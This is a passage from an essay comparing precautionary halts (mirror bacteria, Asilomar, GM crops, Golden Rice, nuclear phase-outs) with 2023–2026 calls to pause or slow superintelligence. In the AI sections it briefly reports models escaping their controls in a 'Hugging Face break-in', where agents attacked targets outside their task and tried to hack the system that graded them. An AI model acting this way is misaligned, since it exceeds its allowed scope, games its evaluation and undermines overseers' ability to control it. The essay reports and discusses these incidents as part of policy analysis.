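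Applied everywhere, such a rule would stop almost any technology. It is easier to defend here because Adamala and colleagues could describe how the harm would happen and thought a ban would sacrifice very little, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. In the earlier break-even example, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 1% to about 0.001% if the benefit were a thousand times smaller. Someone who thought a disaster from mirror bacteria very unlikely could therefore still want a permanent ban without ignoring probability.

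### Objections to the mirror-life warning

Not everyone agrees that the benefits are small. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has concentrated on the dangers, although mirror bacteria also bring "exciting opportunities". To change the conclusion, a critic would have to name an important benefit that requires a living mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues considered two possible benefits, cheaper manufacture of mirror molecules and treatments that use live cells, and found other ways to get both.

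A more serious doubt is whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. Ireland points out that some of the sugars the body uses to tell its own cells from foreign ones already occur in different mirror forms in different species, so immune systems may detect more than the signatories fear. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, thinks scientists should test this next, and says they could do so in a laboratory without moving any closer to making a mirror organism. His centre's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against such an organism.

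Such tests could make the danger look larger or smaller, but they may never satisfy the condition for lifting the halt. At a British government meeting in January 2025, experts concluded that we won't understand many of the risks of mirror life "unless it comes into being", according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026). If they are right, the only conclusive experiment is to create mirror life, which the halt forbids. The halt would then be permanent in practice, which is tolerable only if it sacrifices as little as its supporters believe.

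The hardest disagreement is about which earlier steps to forbid. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror version of the machinery cells use to assemble proteins, because it would bring mirror life much closer. Others want to use it to make drugs, which he could accept if they promised never to put it into a cell. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of an American government board on biosecurity, warns that informed people often can't settle such disputes because they disagree about how to value the risks and benefits as well as about the facts.

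### From a warning to official rules

Scientists and officials met many times in 2025, including at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Participants at the Spirit of Asilomar, a meeting held for the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar conference, signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

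The concern also crossed the political divide between China and the United States. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and an American group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. Both are private bodies, so their statement doesn't commit either government. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

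On 20 July 2026, the United States adopted the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026). It prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, including, according to a footnote, "creation of mirror organisms". Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research may lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers much more than mirror life, and specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

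The rule has large gaps. It covers only institutions that take federal money, though it strongly encourages others to adopt similar oversight. Stopping such research everywhere in the country would require a new law, according to another footnote. Purely computational research remains legal, even if it involves designing new organisms, unless foreign institutions on a restricted list take part. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

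Early in 2026, Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared an immediate moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life, a request he considers uncontroversial. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, found that many of the people she consulted thought it was too early for rules, though experts often changed their minds after she took them through scenarios of how things might go wrong. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international working group to recommend where governments should set limits. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) confirmed in November that nobody has created mirror life and that scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years.

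### Why the two halts held

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Several groups in a small field, mostly with public funding | No group known to be trying |
| Distance from the capability | None: scientists were already doing similar experiments | Ten to thirty years |
| Benefits given up | Months of useful research | Few that anyone has identified |
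| Could people undo the harm? | Perhaps not, if a dangerous strain spread | Almost certainly not |
| Condition for lifting the halt | Better knowledge of the hazards or adequate containment | Compelling evidence that mirror life isn't extraordinarily dangerous |

The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium is better evidence than the mirror bacteria case that a voluntary halt can work, because the scientists who observed it were already able to do the experiments. They gave up a head start in one of the most exciting fields in biology. But the halt lasted only seven months, and they knew they could argue for resuming at an upcoming conference. They also knew one another and depended on the same few funders and journals, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have found it hard to publish the results.

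Scientists became less disciplined as the rewards grew. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but other biologists learned of the breach only months later, from a report in *Science*. The stakes were low, and the NIH soon certified the plasmid, but a similar lapse with mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

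The mirror-life halt has held for two years, which proves little because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. It will be harder to maintain once the work is cheap enough for a small laboratory, because a single country or individual could then break it. British experts have noted that existing disease surveillance would not recognise a mirror organism. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test that uses dyes that emit differently polarised light depending on the handedness of the molecules they bind to. They suggest that inspectors could use the test, which is still only a proposal, to check compliance with a future treaty.

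### Whether Asilomar is a model for AI

AI researchers borrowed Asilomar's name and setting for a January 2017 conference that produced 23 principles for AI. The principles include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, but not a halt. More recently, advocates of a moratorium on superintelligence have asked for much more than Berg's committee did.

Someone who cites Asilomar as a precedent for stopping AI has to accept that its participants resumed most of their work while still largely ignorant of the danger, because they believed they could contain it. Their confidence rested on bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, which they insisted scientists rigorously test before relying on them. AI developers have nothing comparable for a superintelligent system. Even existing systems sometimes get past their controls, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face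 break-in. AI development would not meet Berg and colleagues' 1974 condition for resuming work until developers have containment that works.

The Asilomar approach of matching safeguards to danger has influenced AI more than the moratorium has. In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels" for its models, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. An AI company that sets its own levels can also change them, whereas with microbes, experts outside the laboratory could judge which level an experiment needed, and a funder could withdraw its money if a scientist ignored them.

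Commercial pressure is the largest difference. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but no industry existed yet, and Boyer did not start Genentech until 1976. In his 2008 article, Berg advised scientists worried about a new technology to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard, AI developers have missed their chance for a purely voluntary halt, which is a reason for governments to impose one if the danger justifies it.

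The mirror-life warning is a closer match for the size of the harm, and for the idea of forbidding one dangerous thing while leaving related research free. People who want to ban superintelligence but keep medical AI are proposing something similar, but they would find the line harder to draw. A mirror bacterium is either alive or it isn't, and companies don't sell partial versions. AI developers approach superintelligence by improving products that many people already use, so the kind of dispute biologists are having about one or two enabling tools would extend to much of the industry. A ban would also give up far more, because AI's expected benefits are large, and it would have to take effect much sooner than the decade or more that biologists think they have.

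AI developers could still imitate the 1974 letter on a small scale. Its signatories named two types of experiment so precisely that any colleague could tell what to avoid, stopped doing them, and set a date to meet. They did this without trying to stop a whole field or settle how dangerous it was. The leading AI companies could do the same with, for example, training runs in which a system improves its successor without human review. This would commit them to very little, and it would show outsiders whether the companies can keep even a short, narrow promise to one another.

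## Genetically modified crops and nuclear power: the costs of precaution

The biologists who halted their own experiments could judge what they were giving up. Governments more often restrict other people's work as a precaution, over the objections of developers who deny that it could cause a catastrophe. The European Union did this to genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, and Germany and Japan did it to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Few people thought either technology could end humanity, although Taleb and his co-authors did count GM crops as a risk of ruin. Economists have since tried to calculate what the precautions cost, and their figures can be used to assess the two best-known objections to precautionary principles.

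### Europe's approval freeze

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law ordered the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain, and applications stalled at various stages. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

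The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. American farm groups estimated their lost maize sales at about $300 million a year. WTO members may choose how much protection they want for health and the environment, but they must base restrictions on a risk assessment and complete their approval procedures without undue delay. In *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a WTO panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had approved. WTO rules allow provisional bans when there is too little scientific evidence for a risk assessment, but the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops.

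The panel found that leaving applicants without an answer for years broke the rules. It accepted that a cautious government might reject a crop or attach conditions to it, and it did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether the precautionary principle is part of general international law. Europe's farmers still grow very few GM crops, and since 2015 EU law has let member states ban their cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety.

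### Golden Rice

The most serious accusation against precaution concerns Golden Rice, a crop meant for poor children in Asia. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, the orange pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. In 1999 scientists added two genes to rice to make a prototype that does.

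Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.42 million life-years to a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice, or 2.04 million if later years count as much as earlier ones. These are disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. India lost about 2.3 million of them every year to vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman used the pessimistic scenario of an earlier study, in which the rice would save about 204,000 a year, roughly 9% of that annual loss, and assumed that farmers could have had it in 2002.

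They then asked what could make such a delay reasonable. In their model, a government can approve the rice now or wait to find out whether its alleged dangers are real. The government thinks the dangers are as likely to be real as not, and expects to find out in about ten years. Waiting makes sense only if the dangers, if real, would cost at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. The earlier moratorium example involves the same trade-off. Waiting looks more attractive when an answer seems close, so opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision, which is a common tactic.

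All of this depends on Golden Rice having been ready. In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover (2016) attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of breeding the new genes into varieties that grow well in the Philippines, the country closest to releasing the rice. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), they call it "silly" to say that the rice was basically ready in 2002. As late as 2017, the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the rice, said it still had to develop suitable varieties, get them approved and show that they improved people's vitamin A levels.

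Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve one insertion of genes at a time, so developers worked with a single insertion when they could have tested many in parallel. If this is right, precaution also caused some of the breeding trouble, but nobody has worked out how much. Each year that the rice would have been late even without the regulation reduces the undiscounted total by about 204,000 life-years.

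Abi Olvera, who directs research at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, made a wider estimate. Her *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026) attributes about 106,000 child deaths across eleven countries between 2006 and 2024 to the delay, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. About 79,000 of the deaths are in India. She allows for children who already get vitamin A supplements and assumes that the rice would have spread gradually to at most 70% of the crop it could reach.

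She publishes her formula, so anyone can test it. Her result depends heavily on two assumptions. She assumes that the body needs 3.8 units of beta-carotene to make one unit of vitamin A, a ratio measured in healthy adults who ate Golden Rice, whereas the World Health Organization's general figure for plants is 12 to 1. She also assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives storage, although she cites a study that found only about 13% left after ten weeks.

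| Assumptions | Child deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| Olvera's central estimate | About 106,000 |
| 12 to 1 conversion | About 53,000 |
| 13% survives storage | About 40,000 |
| Both changes | About 20,000 |

The death toll in the bottom row is a fifth of the headline figure, but still a terrible loss. The rice's critics and supporters also disagree about who is responsible. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) attributes all the deaths to Greenpeace's campaign, although Olvera's model assumes that the rice was ready by 2005 and does not separately account for the breeding problems.

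Olvera reports that no country was growing Golden Rice commercially in 2026. Food-safety regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines have approved it, and in July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit and stopped cultivation, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its environmental effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The Rio Declaration's weak precautionary principle uses nearly the same phrase, but the court treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason for a ban, as strong versions of the principle do. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine variety, has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, and Olvera lists the case as pending.

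Bangladesh has been considering an application for Golden Rice since 2017. Begum (2019), in *No Golden Rice farming now*, reports that the environment ministry sent it back for more research because officials could not agree. The Philippines approved a different GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists that helped bring the Golden Rice case, wants that rice suspended as well. It argues in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which new seeds will not fix. That may be true in the long run, but children who are short of vitamin A now need it before wages rise.

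### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium on Germany's oldest reactors. Those reactors never reopened, and Germany closed its last three remaining reactors in April 2023.

Merkel also appointed an ethics commission, whose members disagreed about how to judge the risk. Some rejected nuclear power categorically, because they thought no benefit could offset an accident that nobody could contain. Others wanted to weigh its risks against those of other energy sources. They all agreed that safer alternatives existed, so they were able to recommend together that the reactors close within a decade. But in the meantime, much of the replacement electricity came from coal.

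Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha measured the effect in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). Using hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2017, when ten of the country's seventeen reactors closed, they trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions. They then ran the model with and without the closures. The difference shows that the nuclear power was replaced mostly by coal and imported electricity.

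They estimate that the phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. In their 2019 working paper, they had estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion, and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They assume that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the phase-out. If giving up nuclear power made Germany build renewables faster, the true cost was lower.

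On the working paper's figure, the closures would have saved lives overall only if they prevented accidents that would have killed more than 1,100 people a year on average. A 2005 United Nations-backed report estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. At that toll, Germany would have needed to avert a Chernobyl about every three and a half years. Even at a toll of 60,000, which some critics of the official figures have defended, it would have needed to avert one every 55 years. The world's reactors have produced one accident on that scale in close to 20,000 reactor-years of operation.

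Japan shut down its reactors too, and the utilities that had relied on them bought fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with different price rises and found that where electricity cost more, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that contain 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be more than 4,500. By comparison, they cite about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and very few attributed to radiation.

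Japanese officials were also urging households to save electricity, so prices may not have been the only reason people turned down the heating. The government could also have prevented many of these deaths by subsidising winter heating while the reactors stayed shut. The study is strong evidence against an abrupt shutdown that ignores its side effects, but weaker evidence against closing reactors at all.

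These cases are also a biased sample, because people who study the costs of precaution naturally choose technologies that turned out fairly safe rather than harmful ones such as asbestos. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had presented as regulation against imaginary dangers, and judged that only four fit that description.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses examples like these to argue that strong precautionary principles give no guidance at all. He develops the argument most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005):

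1. A strong principle forbids any course that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe.
2. Halting a technology might also cause serious harm, either because people lose its benefits or because they replace it with something dangerous.
3. Nobody can show that halting is safe.
4. The principle therefore forbids both going ahead and halting.

The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which covers any threat to human health, would forbid Germany both to run its reactors and to burn more coal in their place. Sunstein calls the principle paralysing. His objection differs from Manson's earlier one about imaginary catastrophes because the harms on both sides are real and sometimes measurable.

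Yet people do use the principle and feel guided by it. Sunstein argues that this is only because psychological habits lead us to overlook some of the risks. We fear losing what we have more than we regret missing a gain, so a contaminated field troubles us more than vitamins that people never received. Vivid disasters come to mind easily, and when we picture one we tend to forget how unlikely it is. Many of us assume that nature is benign, which makes an engineered plant seem more suspect than the deficiency it was meant to treat. We also look at one risk at a time and overlook the effects a ban will have elsewhere.

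One reply is that the principle applies to actions, not omissions. On this view, a company that plants a harmful crop injures someone, while a government that withholds a useful one only fails to help. The distinction matters in private morality but is less convincing for governments, because ordering a reactor to close is itself an action.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He agrees that a principle that rules out every option is useless, so his version requires a precaution to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that if several precautions pass that test, we should choose the least costly.

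Suppose a government adopts the rule "if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to kill a thousand people, stop it". The rule would require Germany to close its reactors but forbid it from replacing them with coal, so switching from nuclear to coal fails Steel's consistency requirement. Closing coal plants first and reactors afterwards would pass if renewables could fill the gap. A ban on Golden Rice similarly fails unless the government can supply vitamin A some other way. The requirement rules out the bans that Sunstein most likes to criticise, but the principle can still recommend others.

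An advocate could adjust the harm and knowledge conditions until they support only the ban he or she prefers. Steel guards against this by requiring the same conditions to apply to both the technology and the precaution. This makes manipulation harder, but someone must still judge how severe a harm must be and how much evidence is enough.

Sunstein does defend a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms, in *Laws of Fear* and later in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). In its mildest form, regulators would take the expected value of unlikely disasters seriously, including the social upheaval they would cause, because people often ignore dangers they have never experienced. He would also let a society pay something extra to avoid the worst outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance. If regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, he accepts maximin in some cases, which means eliminating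 the worst outcome. But they must first check that doing so would not be ruinously expensive or create equally grave dangers.

### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson's objection is more abstract. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) he proved that a precautionary rule for fatal outcomes conflicts with three conditions that sound like common sense. The rule says that if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should prefer the other act. The three conditions are:

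- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we should not prefer the other.
- *Archimedes.* If we make an act worse by making its poorer non-fatal results more likely, some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- *Total order.* We can rank any two acts, and our rankings don't run in circles.

No way of choosing can satisfy both the precautionary rule and all three conditions. The rule conflicts mainly with the Archimedes condition. For example, one operation might kill one patient in a hundred and cure the rest, while a second kills slightly fewer but leaves every survivor in constant pain. Under Archimedes, the second operation would be exactly as good as the first at some death rate below one in a hundred. Under the precautionary rule, the second is better whenever its death rate is lower, even by one patient in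 a billion.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputed three of Peterson's premises. Peterson assumes that we can compare how likely the fatal outcomes are, but people mostly appeal to precaution when they can't. His Archimedes condition requires that a fatal outcome and lesser harms can be weighed on one scale, which many defenders of precaution deny. Peterson's rule is also a poor statement of the principle. No treaty requires governments to accept unlimited costs for the smallest reduction in the chance of a disaster, and the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures.

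The third point is the strongest objection. Peterson's theorem is valid, but it refutes a rule that few lawmakers have ever adopted. Boyer-Kassem conjectures, but does not prove, that a better-stated principle is coherent. His reply gives less support to the argument from acknowledged risk, because that argument's phrase "whatever the probability" sounds much like the rule Peterson refutes.

### The proactionary principle

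The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle shifts the burden of proof from innovators to those who would restrict them. He first published it in 2004 on behalf of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. More argued that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity, so anyone proposing a restriction must justify it with the available science rather than public fears, and must count the opportunities lost as well as the direct costs. He would consider restrictions only when a harm is both severe and significantly probable, and would deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

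The proactionary principle seems right for Golden Rice. Blindness from vitamin A deficiency is a known threat, while the alleged dangers of the rice are hypothetical. If the rice had caused trouble, farmers could have gone back to ordinary seed. The principle would have served people much worse with asbestos, because proof of harm came too late.

More's rule reverses the strong precautionary principle but has a similar weakness, because it settles doubtful cases by deciding in advance which side has to prove its case. It also leaves "significantly probable" undefined, so a supporter could accept Hubinger's 10% as grounds for restricting AI or dismiss it as a hypothetical threat.

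### When the feared harm is extinction

Sunstein's objection is strongest when the harms on both sides are of similar size, as with reactors and coal. It is much weaker against a precautionary principle that applies only to human extinction. Such a principle doesn't forbid delaying Golden Rice, since even 106,000 deaths fall far short of extinction. It can forbid a technology without also forbidding halting it, and so passes Steel's consistency test, unless the halt might plausibly cause extinction too.

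Forgone benefits still have to be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year, so that halting it for ten years loses 10 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the halt saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Counting future generations would make that threshold much lower. Harms of the size measured in Germany and Japan are therefore too small to outweigh the case for a halt when the risk is several per cent, even if AI's forgone benefits are hundreds of times larger than those of Golden Rice. If the halt removes only a one-in-a-billion risk, it saves about eight lives in expectation, far fewer than the 10 million it loses.

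Peterson's theorem applies at any scale. Someone might reasonably reject the Archimedes condition for extinction because no number of lesser harms adds up to the end of humanity. But the rule would then require people to accept permanent poverty and disease to cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Most people who say that nothing could outweigh extinction would not accept that, which suggests they have a threshold in mind.

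More's preference for known threats over hypothetical ones fails here, because nobody can learn from an extinction and change course.

Sunstein's warning about substitutes is the part of his argument that holds up best. Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, which was more dangerous in a different way. Likewise, if one country stops developing AI on its own, developers elsewhere who are no more careful may build it instead.

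## Calls to halt superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Most people who propose halting advanced AI want every developer to stop together, because they expect the others to carry on if only one stops. They disagree about what should stop, for how long and on what grounds. Since September 2026 they have had to answer company leaders who accept much of the danger but want to slow development rather than halt it.

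### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree to one. They also held that nobody should develop powerful AI until people were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable, which is a strong precautionary principle.

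No leading laboratory paused. Musk started his own AI company the same year and has since indicated that he joined the race because it would happen with or without him.

In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers. The second is about consent, which a small group can't give on everyone else's behalf, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would fail it if most people didn't want one. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

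Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new AI data centres instead. His reasons include safety, lost jobs and the power of a few very rich men. Such a moratorium would limit companies' future computing power, but they could keep training more capable systems in their existing data centres.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming much more capable, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing systems.

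The coalition would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which developers call FLOP.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations, so the limit would rule out another model on that scale. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips used to train AI. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise get around the limit by using their computing power more efficiently. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused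 to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify these measures. They point out that governments impose strict safeguards, such as those in the nuclear industry, against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They attribute the 10% estimate to "many" experts. The median answer in the large surveys was 5%, but using that figure barely weakens the comparison.

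The comparison shows that the risk is unusually high, but it doesn't show that a ban is the best way to reduce it. To argue for a ban, Scher and colleagues rely on the separate claim that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that regulators wouldn't know how to solve it either. They accept that bans are rarely the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They also list the drawbacks of this one: the loss of beneficial AI, losses for industry and investors, the loss of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and some added risk of authoritarian rule. Their case follows the evidence reading of the argument from acknowledged risk, and includes a probability and a comparison of harms.

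The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues may already need revising. They wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, and warned that advances in capability could make the agreement less effective. Ten months later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been drastically speeding up progress since the summer.

### "Pacing" the frontier

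In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 names as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

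The Hugging Face break-in made the question of whether to halt more urgent. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it emerged only afterwards that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Coxon then resigned, and Hubinger replied.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that, in the break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

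His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

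Sam Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports, and Demis Hassabis also supported slower progress. Altman wrote that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had gone slightly further and spoken of international arrangements for deciding when development should "slow or stop".

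Amodei ruled out stopping AI development. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that if democracies don't build it, authoritarian governments will. He also believes developers can make it safe if they have enough time, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that the models of the day couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now says researchers can learn a great deal from the models. This fits the earlier point that waiting is most useful when it produces knowledge. But the 2023 signatories also wanted time to write rules and set up oversight, which didn't require better models to study. If they had got that time,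 the evaluators and standards Amodei proposed in 2026 might already have existed.

### Reactions, and what followed

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is more optimistic about AI's future, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes some technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. The disagreement is as much about who can be trusted as about how large the risk is. A company that thinks its own systems are safe has no reason to wait for a rival whose systems aren't. But if Amodei is right that similar incidents have happened across the industry, there is little reason to trust a company's confidence in its own safeguards. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

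Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little, or was the wrong person to ask for it. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), points to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps companies in their relative positions benefits the leader, which is a good reason to have governments set the limits.

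Amodei's own position had changed considerably within the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs and proposed a regulator that could block the release of unsafe models. He wrote that tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on how people build it.

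By then the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and had published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to those he proposes. Campaigners had also asked a court to freeze development.

On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States shouldn't pause alone, but should try for a global pause that included China. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he put the chance of China joining at "very low". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would want the pause to be verifiable. In November he had objected to a pause itself and doubted its chances, but by December his main objection was that other countries might not take part.

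| Proposal | What would change | Until when | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody can reliably control such systems |
| Statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Safety and consent |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | No large training runs or related research | Researchers solve alignment, perhaps in decades | 10% risk of extinction; no known solution |
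| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress | No end date | Safety work needs time to catch up |
| Amodei, December 2026 | A pause, if China joins | Not specified | The same |

### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

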